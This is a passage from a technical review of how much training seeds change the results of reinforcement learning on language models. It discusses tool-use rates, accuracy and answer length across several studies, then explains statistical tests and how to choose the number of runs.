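Similarity between answers to the same problem can increase or reduce this error. If the model writes code for some problems and never for others, the comparison mixes the effect of code with the difficulty of the problems, and at a ρ of 0.5 the standard error would rise to about 6.6 points. If the model answers most problems both with and without code, the differences in difficulty cancel out and the error can fall below 2 points.

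Rare behaviors are much harder to judge. If only 2% of the 2,048 rollouts use code, that is about 41 rollouts, and the standard error is nearly 8 points. A true advantage of 2 points would then look like a disadvantage in about 40% of batches. Smaller batches also give noisy estimates, even when the behavior is common. With 64 rollouts per step, as for the smaller *CODESCOUT* model, and a tool share of 40%, the standard error is about 13 points.

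Errors in single batches partly average out over many steps because each update is small. If the model changed little over ten steps of 2,048 rollouts each, the standard error of the average gap would fall from 2.3 to 0.7 points. Chance should therefore matter most while a behavior is rare, which is when an onset would begin.

### One recipe from three starting points

Hu and colleagues show how far apart runs with the same reinforcement learning recipe can end. They first trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 demonstrations each. Of these, 1,500 used tools, with one call each for the Low model, two or three for the Medium model, and four or more for the High model. The other 500 used no tools and were the same for all three. They then trained each model with the same 32 steps of GRPO.

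| Starting model | Accuracy before and after | Share with a tool call before | Limit under the formula | Share with a tool call after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.3% to 67.7% | 67.7% | 68% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 47.4% to 67.7% | 58.5% | 46% | 20.8% |
| High | 43.5% to 66.2% | 50.6% | 28% | 5.4% |

The three models ended within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy, but one called tools on three questions in four and another on one in twenty, a difference that accuracy scores alone don't reveal.

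The limits in the table are rough estimates that treat the whole test as one question. They also assume that rollouts without a tool call were as accurate as the same model's answers when Hu and colleagues removed the tools. For the High model, this gives an initial accuracy of about 24% for rollouts with a tool call and 64% for those without.

The formula correctly predicts the order of the three models, but the actual changes were larger than it allows. Averaging over different questions doesn't fully explain the difference. In the formula, a correct rollout never becomes less likely, so the share of rollouts that call a tool can't fall below the initial share that called a tool and were correct. For the High model that floor is about 12%, but its final share was 5.4%. The floor would be lower if the model had mostly skipped tools on easy questions. Otherwise, something outside the formula,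 such as weights shared across questions, must have reduced tool use further.

Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to the demonstrations. The High demonstrations averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before each tool call, compared with 623 in the Low ones, so they may have taught the model to call tools without a good reason. To test this, the researchers trained for more passes on only 320 of the High demonstrations, chosen mainly for long reasoning before each call. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 66.2% for the full High set.

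A random selection matched to the same mix of tools, sources and lengths reached 68.4%. The filtered set's remaining lead of 1.4 points is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full High set and the filtered set. Across three seeds, accuracy for the High set had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The filtered set did better with every seed, but its average lead was 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 in the main results, which used the least accurate of the three High runs.

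The experiment in the table varied the demonstrations but not the seed, and the paper reports one tool-use curve for each starting model. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 70-point gap between Low and High. For two runs to differ by that much one time in 20, the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 25 points. For the 15-point gap between Medium and High, it would have to be only about 6 points, and the paper does not estimate the spread in tool use.

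In a longer pair of runs, Hu and colleagues trained the High model and the filtered model for 64 steps and tracked the share of questions on which each model called a tool.

| Starting model | Start | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 24 | Step 32 | Step 48 | Step 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59.8% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 36.0% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 5.2% | 8.8% | 19.1% |

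At step 32, where the main runs ended, tool use seemed to have collapsed in both the filtered model and the High model. By step 64, the filtered model was using tools on nearly one question in five, while the High model had almost stopped. The filtered demonstrations may have left the model with tool calls useful enough for its tool use to recover, or this run may have recovered by luck.

The High model's figures also differ from those in the main results, where it started at 50.6% and reached 5.4% at step 32. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have measured tool use on different questions, or the figures may come from a separate round of training.

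The three-seed repetition could have helped to settle this, but Hu and colleagues report only accuracy for it. They tested every final model with tools available, so counting the tool calls in the answers they scored would give the between-run spread in final tool use for both sets of demonstrations without further training.

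## What repeated runs have shown

Researchers ran into seed variance with simulated agents before anyone trained language models to call tools. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained one agent ten times with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. One split therefore shows that even an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often this happens.

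Several recent studies have retrained language models with more than one seed. None of those described in this section reports tool-call counts or initiation rates for each seed, or measures the share of published tool-call onsets that recur. The nearest evidence concerns accuracy and other behaviors, such as how a program fails or whether a model's reasoning affects its decisions.

### Accuracy

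Li Chen and colleagues report some of the closest agreement between runs. Across three GRPO runs of their best recipe, the highest and lowest accuracy differed by 0.9 points on screenshots like those used in training and by 0.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with professional software. The difference was 0.4 points, or two questions out of 510, on OSWorld-G, which covers general computer tasks. Testing added nothing to this spread, because one checkpoint tested three times on different GPUs gave 278 correct answers each time.

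They conclude that, on every benchmark they report, the spread between seeds is smaller than the gap between their best recipe and any recipe that skipped reinforcement learning or started it late. Their scores support this on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the smallest such gap is 1.0 points, and on OSWorld-G, where it is 2.9. But on the familiar screenshots, the same model scored 76.5% both before and after reinforcement learning, so there is no gap. They also ran each competing recipe only once, and the spread for those recipes could be larger than the best recipe's.

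The reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on the same benchmarks. If Li Chen and colleagues also chose the three seeds' checkpoints this way, that would have narrowed the spread between seeds, because the highest of ten independent readings varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single reading.

GRPO runs don't always agree this well, as the 12-point standard deviation in *Never Stop Thinking* shows. PPO runs also depend on a value model, and Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested how reliably such models learn. They froze a language model that solves mathematics problems and trained value models to predict whether its partial solutions would end in a correct answer. They repeated this ten times at each of several value model sizes between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Larger value models predicted hardly any better,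 and the error varied sharply between seeds at every size. Value models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score were more consistent.

PPO curves, such as those of Feng and colleagues, may therefore contain a source of randomness that GRPO avoids. This experiment kept the language model fixed, so how much this randomness affects behavior is unknown.

### How programs fail

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring results on behavior in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming and varied how strictly the reward tested each program. The loosest rewards ran only tests with short inputs, which a slow program can pass, and the strictest ran every test. They counted each failed program as a resource-limit failure if it ran out of time or memory, or as a correctness failure if it crashed or gave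 a wrong answer.

They repeated three of their six reward settings with three seeds each, at both model sizes. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter model's results after 6,000 steps under the strictest reward and under a loose one that ignored inputs of 1,000 characters or more. It gives means and standard deviations over the three runs.

| Measure | Loose reward | All tests |
|---|---|---|
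| Resource-limit failures on hard problems | 17.3 ± 1.3% | 8.7 ± 0.9% |
| Correctness failures on hard problems | 37.5 ± 0.7% | 49.0 ± 3.3% |
| Programs that pass | 61.7 ± 0.5% | 61.6 ± 0.2% |

The stricter reward halved resource-limit failures, a drop of 8.6 points, while the standard deviation between runs was about 1 point. The share of programs that passed barely changed. A caption labels these pass rates as results on the hard problems, but the failure rates on those problems leave at most 45% of programs correct, so the pass rates must cover the whole benchmark.

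Some of the spread in the table is probably noise from testing. Zheng and colleagues usually sampled ten answers to each of the 123 hard problems. If they did so here and ρ is 0.5, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points, even if the three runs had produced identical models. Only the 3.3-point spread for correctness failures clearly exceeds this. The spread between seeds always includes the noise of measuring each run, so a small test can make training look less repeatable than it is.

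The six models, each trained with a different reward, provide another kind of repetition. After 400 steps, they had nearly the same mix of failures. By step 3,600, they had spread out in exactly the order of their rewards' strictness. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 720.

The mix of failures changed because the rewards treated slow programs differently, so the change isn't emergent in the sense used in papers on tool use. Zheng and colleagues also trained models that could call Python or use a terminal, and saw the same trade-off. But they repeated only the runs without tools, so we don't know how much the results with tools vary between runs.

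### An effect that changes sign

*Why2Speak* examines a decision that resembles the choice to call a tool. An 8-billion-parameter model follows a conversation between several people, reasons in writing, and then either speaks or stays silent. The paper tests whether the reasoning influences the decision by measuring how often the decision changes when the reasoning is cut off halfway, and how often it changes when the reasoning is replaced with neutral filler of the same length.

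Before reinforcement learning, the model changed its decision in 27.7% of cases when given half of its own reasoning and in 40.3% when given filler. The 12.6-point difference, called the dependence gap, estimates how much the content of the reasoning matters. A negative gap would mean that half of the reasoning changed decisions more often than filler did.

They then trained the model with GRPO under two rewards, using three seeds for each. The first reward was given only for correct decisions, and the second added a bonus when completing the reasoning changed the decision.

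| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +4.6 points | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 | 9.1 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 | 2.4 |

With the simpler reward, a researcher who trained only with seed 3 would report that reasoning matters a great deal, while one who trained only with seed 2 would report the opposite. Both results are statistically significant when tested on individual conversations (p < 0.002), but these tests support conclusions only about each trained model, not about the usual effect of training with that reward.

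The same problem affects the comparison between rewards. Pairing one run from each row gives nine single-run comparisons. The bonus looks better in six, worse in two and equal in one, with differences from −4.7 to +18.0 points. The authors conclude that the spread between runs exceeds the difference between the rewards, and that the training run should be the unit of comparison.

All six trained models have a smaller gap than the 12.6 points measured before training, which suggests that reinforcement learning weakened the influence of reasoning under both rewards. This is weaker evidence than six agreeing runs would normally provide, because all six comparisons use the same starting measurement. If that measurement was high by chance, most of the trained models would fall below it even if training had no effect.

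The training recipe may explain the large spread. Each step used 16 prompts with 8 rollouts each, but on about 15 of the 16 prompts, all rollouts earned the same reward. The model was learning from roughly one prompt per step, and the seed determined which one. In another version with more varied rollouts, about 13 of 16 prompts contributed. Repeating that version with several seeds would show whether a stronger signal makes runs more alike.

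The rate at which the model speaks would be the closest equivalent to a tool initiation rate. The paper's error rates imply that the model spoke at about 25% of moments before reinforcement learning and about 36% after training for correct decisions, which would appear as a rise on a behavior curve. The paper doesn't report this rate for each seed, so it could vary between seeds as much as the dependence gap does.

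### One failed run in three

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* studies supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but it is useful here because it measured several behaviors in the same three runs. Each run fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek, and only the seed changed between runs. The model has 36 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for any one token.

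| Seed | Accuracy | Score on logic questions | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 132 to 152 words in all three runs |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | |

The run with seed 43 scored 7.5 points below the other two on accuracy, and four in ten of its answers lacked the line that the prompt had asked for. This spread invalidated five earlier conclusions about training data and recipes, which were based on single runs. For example, a model trained on examples selected for well-structured reasoning scored 69.5%, while one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0%.

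One effect on accuracy held up across repeated runs. Leaving out a second phase of training on examples without reasoning raised accuracy by 6.9 points. This is less than the 7.7-point range between seeds, but the estimate comes from 15 separately trained models, and by the paper's calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

The language of the reasoning hardly varied between seeds. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning texts was mostly Greek, and afterwards the typical text was entirely Greek with every seed. The authors point out that a measure at its maximum has little room to vary, so they consider the length of the reasoning better evidence of stability. Length could have varied but stayed within 20 words, compared with a median of about 1,010 words before fine-tuning.

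Greedy decoding may explain part of the swing in answer format, because it can make a small change in a model look abrupt. The logic questions allow the answers true, false and unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it had started to call them unknown.

### Shorter answers without repeated runs

Many papers plot response length, and claims about efficiency often draw on it. In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a change to GRPO that shortens answers without changing the reward. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and the training program keeps 8. The program keeps the proportion of correct answers roughly the same but tends to select short correct answers and long incorrect ones, so the update favors shorter answers.

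The new method gave shorter answers than ordinary GRPO in all 25 comparisons, which covered five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks each. But the five benchmarks for each model test the same trained weights, so only five of the comparisons are independent. All five would favor the new method by chance one time in 32. Averaged over the benchmarks, the reductions were between 25% and 49%, less than the 30% to 70% in the abstract.

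The main text gives no results by seed, but a second comparison gives a rough idea of how much answer length can drift. Chen and colleagues also trained two of the models with ordinary GRPO using 16 answers per prompt instead of 8, which lengthened answers by 19% and 11%. Some of that change may be a real effect of the larger group, and some may be chance. The new method shortened the same two models' answers by 35% and 49%, which is more than this drift, though not by a wide margin for the first model.

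Average length can also be unsteady because a few long answers dominate it. These tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens. If 10% of a model's answers ran to that limit instead of stopping at 4,000 tokens, the average would rise by 2,800 tokens, while the median would barely move. A seed that leaves a model slightly more prone to run on without finishing could therefore shift the average a lot.

Chen and colleagues also attribute small losses in accuracy, of up to 1.5 points on the harder benchmarks, to chance, calling them "well within the range of ordinary training stochasticity". This is plausible, but without repeated runs nobody knows that range for their recipe. By the same reasoning, chance could also explain the gains of 2 or 3 points on some of the same benchmarks, which they present as possible improvements.

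### Which measures held steady

The table puts the results on a common scale. The standard deviations for *Why2Speak* and the Greek study come from the individual runs, and those for Li Chen and colleagues are estimates from the range of three scores.

| Study | Model and training | Runs | Measure | Standard deviation between runs | Effect claimed or observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Chen and colleagues | 2 billion parameters, GRPO | 3 | Accuracy on OSWorld-G | about 0.2 points | +7.0 points over the untrained model |
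| Li Chen and colleagues | same | 3 | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro | about 0.3 points | +3.5 points over the untrained model |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 3 per reward | Programs that pass | 0.2 to 0.5 points | none between rewards |
| Zheng and colleagues | same | 3 per reward | Resource-limit failures | 0.9 to 1.3 points | 8.6 points between rewards |
| Zheng and colleagues | same | 3 per reward | Correctness failures | 0.7 to 3.3 points | 11.5 points between rewards |
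| *Why2Speak* | 8 billion, GRPO | 3 per reward | Dependence gap | 2.4 to 9.1 points | 5.6 points between rewards, which the authors treat as noise |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 36 billion, supervised | 3 | Accuracy | 4.4 points | most effects smaller than the range between seeds |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | same | 3 | Missing final line | 20 points | none claimed for these runs |
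| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | same | 3 | Length of reasoning | 11 words | from about 1,010 words to about 150 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.5 to 32 billion, modified GRPO | none by seed in the main text | Response length | unknown | 25% to 49% shorter |

Accuracy isn't always steadier than behavior. Zheng and colleagues found that both were steady, but in the Greek study accuracy varied by several points while the language and length of reasoning were stable. A small spread in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a tool-use curve from the same runs is reliable. Two models can score the same and work differently, as Hu and colleagues found with different demonstrations.

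Consistent pressure during training probably explains much of the stability. In the Greek study, all the training examples for these runs contained Greek reasoning, so every batch pushed the model the same way. In the programming study, a strict reward penalized slow programs whenever a test exposed them. The simpler reward in *Why2Speak* gave no credit for relying on the reasoning, and this reliance drifted in different directions.

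Tool use under a reward for correct answers could fall into either group, depending on how much the tools improve accuracy. A large rise in tool use on hard calculations should therefore be more likely to recur than a small drift on problems the model can already solve in words. No study here has tested that prediction on tool calls.

Rates near 0% or 100% also look steadier than rates in the middle. Suppose that changing the seed shifts a behavior's log-odds by 0.5 in either direction. A behavior that would otherwise occur in 50% of rollouts would then occur in 38% to 62% of them, while the same shift would move a rate of 98% to between 97% and 99%. A curve that ends near 98%, as in *ReTool*, might therefore end there again with another seed but reach 50% at a very different step.

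Runs may also agree more closely when more prompts contribute to each update. Li Chen and colleagues rewarded clicks according to their distance from the center of the target, so two rollouts seldom earned the same reward and most prompts could contribute. Their runs agreed closely, while those in *Why2Speak*, with about one useful prompt per step, did not. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison can only suggest a cause.

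### How little three runs reveal

Most of these studies used three seeds, enough to reveal a large spread but too few to measure it precisely. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be about half to six times the value calculated from three runs. In the Greek study, the estimate of 4.4 points for accuracy has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The estimate of 0.3 points for Li Chen and colleagues on ScreenSpot-Pro is compatible with a true value of about 2.

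Comparisons between two such estimates are even less reliable. In the programming study, correctness failures had a standard deviation of 3.3 points under one reward and 0.7 under another. If the true spreads were equal, three runs of each would still produce a ratio at least this extreme about 9% of the time. The bonus in *Why2Speak* seems to make the dependence gap more consistent across runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points instead of 9.1, but a ratio at least that extreme would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

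Occasional failures are the hardest to catch. If one run in ten collapses, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and their standard deviation will not reveal the problem. Even if one run in three collapses, all three will succeed 30% of the time. The Greek study happened to include a bad run and suggests that roughly one run in three may end this way, but one failure among three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 90%.

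### Who reports seeds

We can't infer the typical spread in published work from these studies, because the groups that repeat their runs may differ from those that don't. One reason is the compute that repeats require. A run in *Why2Speak* took only two to three hours, so it was easy to repeat. One of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs without tools took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, and few groups have the compute to do that nine times. Compute can't be the whole explanation, though, because their runs with tools took only 16 to 18 hours on the same number of GPUs, and they repeated none of those.

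Authors also choose which runs to repeat. Li Chen and colleagues repeated only their best recipe. The Greek study measured the spread of one recipe on one model, then used it to judge effects on others, and its authors acknowledge that they are assuming the spread carries over. If a recipe was selected because its first run went well, later seeds will tend to do worse, and combining the first run with two new ones will still give a somewhat too favorable result.

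Selective publication could make the spread between runs look smaller or larger than it usually is. Groups that find a small spread have a reason to mention it, because it supports their main result, while groups that find a large one may abandon the result or make the instability their subject, as *Why2Speak* and the Greek study partly did. A standard deviation from these papers therefore can't be treated as typical for a tool-use curve with no repeated runs. The results only provide examples, in which some behaviors recurred almost exactly and others changed by tens of points or reversed.

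## Testing a rise across runs and choosing how many to train

To show that a recipe usually raises a behavior, researchers need several finished runs, a plan written before the first run starts, and calculations that use the number of runs, not rollouts, as the sample size. The calculations are short, but several common tests are unreliable with three or five runs, which is often all a group can train.

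### What to fix before training

The plan should name one main measure, such as the share of rollouts with at least one executed call. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It compares GRPO with a modified version on AIME problems over three training seeds, and reports the share of problems that each model solves at least once in k attempts, for eight values of k from 1 to 256. The modified version led by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points at k = 256, but the differences at k = 1 were −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5. The modification changes how GRPO credits repeated correct solutions, so it makes sense to look for a gain at large k, but the result would be more convincing if k = 256 had been named as the main measure before training.

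The plan also needs an early window and a late window, for example the first ten and the last ten steps. The early window has to be short compared with the time the rise takes. At the average pace in *ToRL*, 0.4 points per step, code use over the first ten steps would average about 2 points above its starting level. The late window should be at the end of the planned run, even if the curve peaks earlier.

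Researchers who measure the starting level on fixed prompts should sample the untrained model again for each run. Otherwise, every comparison with the start depends on one shared measurement, as in *Why2Speak*, and the spread between runs would not reveal an error in that measurement.

The last item is the smallest rise that matters, say 10 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows why this is useful. The paper pre-registered its targets for reinforcement learning, which means they were written down before training. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, and the model stopped putting answers in its reasoning. Its rate of obeying an instruction to think in English also rose by 9.1 points, which the paper calls a real gain that fell short of the target. Without a target, it would have been easy to present that gain as a success.

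For the first two changes, they also trained a control, and neither defect improved under its random rewards. A control like this helps show that the reward caused a change, since a behavior can also drift when the reward carries no information.

Researchers should also decide how many runs to train and how to treat the ones that fail. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against dropping outliers. Animal researchers sometimes exclude animals whose poor performance has a known genetic cause, but reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to discard a bad run.

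### One number per run

Each run then contributes one number, its rise, which is the mean behavior rate in the late window minus the mean in the early window. Patterson and colleagues compare a run to one rat in a maze and a recipe to a subspecies of rat. Timing one rat more often gives a better estimate of that rat's speed, but learning about the subspecies requires more rats.

A test that ignores this can produce absurd results. Suppose we treat the 2,048 rollouts in a *ToRL* batch as independent evidence about the recipe. For a rise in code use from 40% to 80%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But this p-value only tests whether this one model changed, and it would be the same if code use stayed at 40% in every run with a different seed.

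The mistake also produces false discoveries. A recipe might not change tool use on average, while its individual runs drift up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who trains one run and compares 2,048 early rollouts with 2,048 late ones would find a significant change about 77% of the time. Half of those changes would be rises, and more rollouts would make false discoveries more common.

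In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent to click a search filter that it had been ignoring, using a method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation. The models from five training seeds clicked the filter on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the same 21 test screenshots. The paper's 95% interval, calculated from all 105 results together, runs from 44% to 63%. An interval based on the five runs would run from about 5% to 102%. The untrained model clicked the filter 5% of the time, so five runs barely separate the average trained model from the untrained one. The usual interval also fits these results poorly, as its impossible upper limit shows, because all five runs lie more than 20 points from the average of 53%.

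Changing the seed may not be enough to make a run a fair repetition. Sahu and Pandey estimated that the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation in three of their tasks. Most of the rest came from the draw of training data and from differences between runs with identical settings. On the hardest task, the data draw alone accounted for 48%. If a claim is meant to hold for new training prompts, each run needs its own draw of prompts.

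*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its last training stage with several seeds from one starting model, and cautions that the resulting spread does not cover the full training process, since all the runs share the same earlier stages.

### An interval for the average rise

With n runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average rise is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the runs' rises and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. The multiplier allows for the fact that a few runs estimate s poorly. It is 4.303 for three runs and 2.776 for five, and approaches 1.96 as the number grows. Dividing by √n gives the half-width of the interval in standard deviations, which the table lists next to the smallest p-values that two other tests can reach.

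| Runs (per recipe, when comparing two) | Half-width of the t interval | Smallest p, sign test | Smallest p, permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 standard deviations | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

Many papers report the mean ± one standard deviation, which readers can easily mistake for a confidence interval. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* is unusual in stating that its ± values are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests. With three runs, the mean ± one standard deviation contains the true average only about 77% of the time, and the mean ± one standard error about 58%.

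The t interval assumes that the runs' rises are roughly normally distributed, and three or five runs are too few to tell whether they are. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent in a simple simulated world that fails badly in about 5% of its runs. Ten runs will include no failure about 60% of the time, and when all ten succeeded, several standard intervals missed the true average. Estimating the average accurately took about 30 runs. If runs split into two groups, as they did on Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, the average describes neither group, and a list of all the rises is more informative.

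The sign test avoids the assumption by counting how many runs rose. If rises and falls were equally likely, five runs would all move in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. For six runs the probability is 0.031. A researcher who committed before training to looking only for a rise may halve these values, so five out of five is enough. The test ignores the size of the rises, so five rises of 40 points count the same as five rises of half a point.

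### Why the bootstrap fails with few runs

The bootstrap is popular because it also makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A program draws n values from the n observed rises, allowing repeats, and records their average. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This works only if the observed runs represent the full range of possible runs.

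With three runs, a bootstrap sample contains only the lowest value one time in 27, or 3.7% of the time. This is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest observed rise to the highest. It excludes zero whenever all three runs move in the same direction. If the recipe had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, the interval would exclude zero 25% of the time, instead of the 5% expected of a 95% interval.

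Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran into a similar error. They trained an agent to control a simulated running robot and compared two groups of five seeds that used the same code and settings. A t-test still gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero. When they repeatedly split a larger set of such runs in two, comparisons of five runs against five gave a false positive about 10% of the time with the bootstrap and slightly more than 5% with the t-test.

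Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. A year later, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), they raised the minimum to 50. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default, but they work with small simulated tasks where 30 or more runs are practical, and they acknowledge that the method needs more data. With three to ten runs of a language model, the t interval is the safer choice.

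Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals were accurate with about ten or more runs but too narrow with three. Their result doesn't carry over to a single tool-use curve. They combined scores from 26 Atari games and trained separate agents for each game, so ten runs gave them 260 independent scores. A language model tested on 26 benchmarks still comes from one training run.

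### Comparing two recipes

A paper may also claim that one recipe raises tool use more than another. The standard test for this claim is Welch's t-test, which allows the two recipes to have different spreads. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues recommend it after testing six methods on simulated results, although the test still gave false positives up to about 10% of the time when the distributions were skewed. They suggest a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01, in doubtful cases.

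The answer-length study by Chen and colleagues allows a worked case, because an appendix supplies the repeated runs that its main text lacks. Three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 9,256 ± 1,076 tokens per answer on average, and three runs with the modified method wrote 6,753 ± 830. The ± values are standard deviations. The difference is 2,503 tokens, with a standard error of

√(1,076² / 3 + 830² / 3)

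which is about 785. Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.04 and an interval from about 300 to 4,700 tokens. The method therefore does seem to shorten answers, which supports the paper's conclusion, but three runs of each recipe leave it unclear whether the typical saving is 3% or 50%. For a second model, with 3 billion parameters, the same test gives p ≈ 0.006.

A permutation test needs fewer assumptions than a t-test. If the recipes were equivalent, the label on each run would be arbitrary, so the p-value is the fraction of all ways to divide the runs into two groups that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs divide into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run of one recipe beats every run of the other, swapping the labels gives an equally large difference, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per recipe, there are 70 divisions and the minimum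 is 0.029. The smaller p-value for the answer lengths therefore depends on the t-test's assumption of normality.

The 2019 guide advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because they gave too many false positives. The cause is probably how the guide's version counts divisions of the runs. With two runs per recipe, it found a modest difference significant in 30% of trials, but an exact test could never do so because its p-value can't fall below 2/6, or 0.33. Counting the observed division among the extreme ones keeps the false positive rate at or below the significance threshold when the recipes are equivalent.

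### Pairing runs by seed

If both recipes use the same seeds, a researcher can subtract one run's result from the other's within each seed and analyze the differences. The effects of whatever the two runs share, such as the order of prompts, then partly cancel out.

Pairing runs by seed can change the p-value substantially. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the three paired differences of 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points have a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.05, which gives p ≈ 0.03 and an interval from 0.8 to 6.0. Welch's test, which ignores the pairing, gives p ≈ 0.22 on the same six runs because the seeds differed more from each other than the recipes did. The sign test on three gains out of three gives p = 0.25.

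*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also compares GRPO with a modified version on three shared seeds. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the modified version's average accuracy over 32 answers was higher by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for the modified version, so if the runs were unrelated, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.76, but it was 0.17. In both papers, results from runs with the same seed seem to have been correlated, though three pairs are few. Both papers measured accuracy, and none of the studies discussed here has tested whether tool use behaves the same way.

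Three paired differences estimate the spread less precisely than six separate runs, so with three seeds, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.58. With ten seeds, the threshold is about 0.14. The 2019 guide treats reinforcement learning runs as unpaired, while Patterson and colleagues favor pairing if the seed controls the same events in both runs.

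If one random number generator controls everything, a recipe that samples 16 answers per prompt uses up random numbers faster than one that samples 8, so the two soon receive different prompts even if they start from the same seed. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate generators for separate sources of chance. For a language model, one generator could choose the prompts and another could sample the answers. The two runs in a pair should get the same prompts, and each new pair should get a new draw of prompts.

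### How many runs to train

The number of runs depends on the spread between runs, σ, and on the difference Δ that a researcher wants to detect. For comparing two recipes, the standard approximation for the number of runs of each is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 1.28 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ, at 90%. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs needed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies the formula with a σ of 4.4 points, estimated from the accuracy of three supervised runs. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

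Accepting a lower power reduces the number of runs needed. For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 in the formula. With a σ of 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points then takes about 16 runs per recipe, a gain of 3 points takes about 44, and a gain of 2 points about 98. At the speed Li and colleagues measured, training two recipes for 100 steps on one eight-GPU machine would take about six days with 11 runs of each recipe and about 22 days with 40 runs of each.

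σ is hard to estimate. The three runs in the Greek study give such an imprecise estimate that detecting a 6.3-point effect could take as few as 3 or as many as about 400 runs per recipe. Small pilot studies also tend to underestimate σ. With three pilot runs, there is a 22% chance that the estimate is less than half the true value, which would lead a researcher to plan fewer than a quarter of the runs needed. In their 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues recommend 20 pilot runs and then training more runs than the formula gives. Few groups that train language models can do that, but they can calculate the number of runs for several plausible values of σ and plan for one of the larger values.

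### A 40-point rise

Large rises need far fewer runs. To test whether a single recipe raises a behavior above its starting level, the factor of 2 drops out:

n = ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rises. None of the studies described so far reports it for tool use, so the table uses three assumed values, with a true average rise of 40 points, the size reported in *ToRL*. The formula underestimates how many runs are needed when the number is this small, because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimate of σ. The last column gives the number of runs needed for about 90% power with the t interval.

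| Standard deviation of the rises | Runs by the formula | Runs needed with the t interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 3 |
| 20 points | 3 | 5 |
| 30 points | 6 | 8 |

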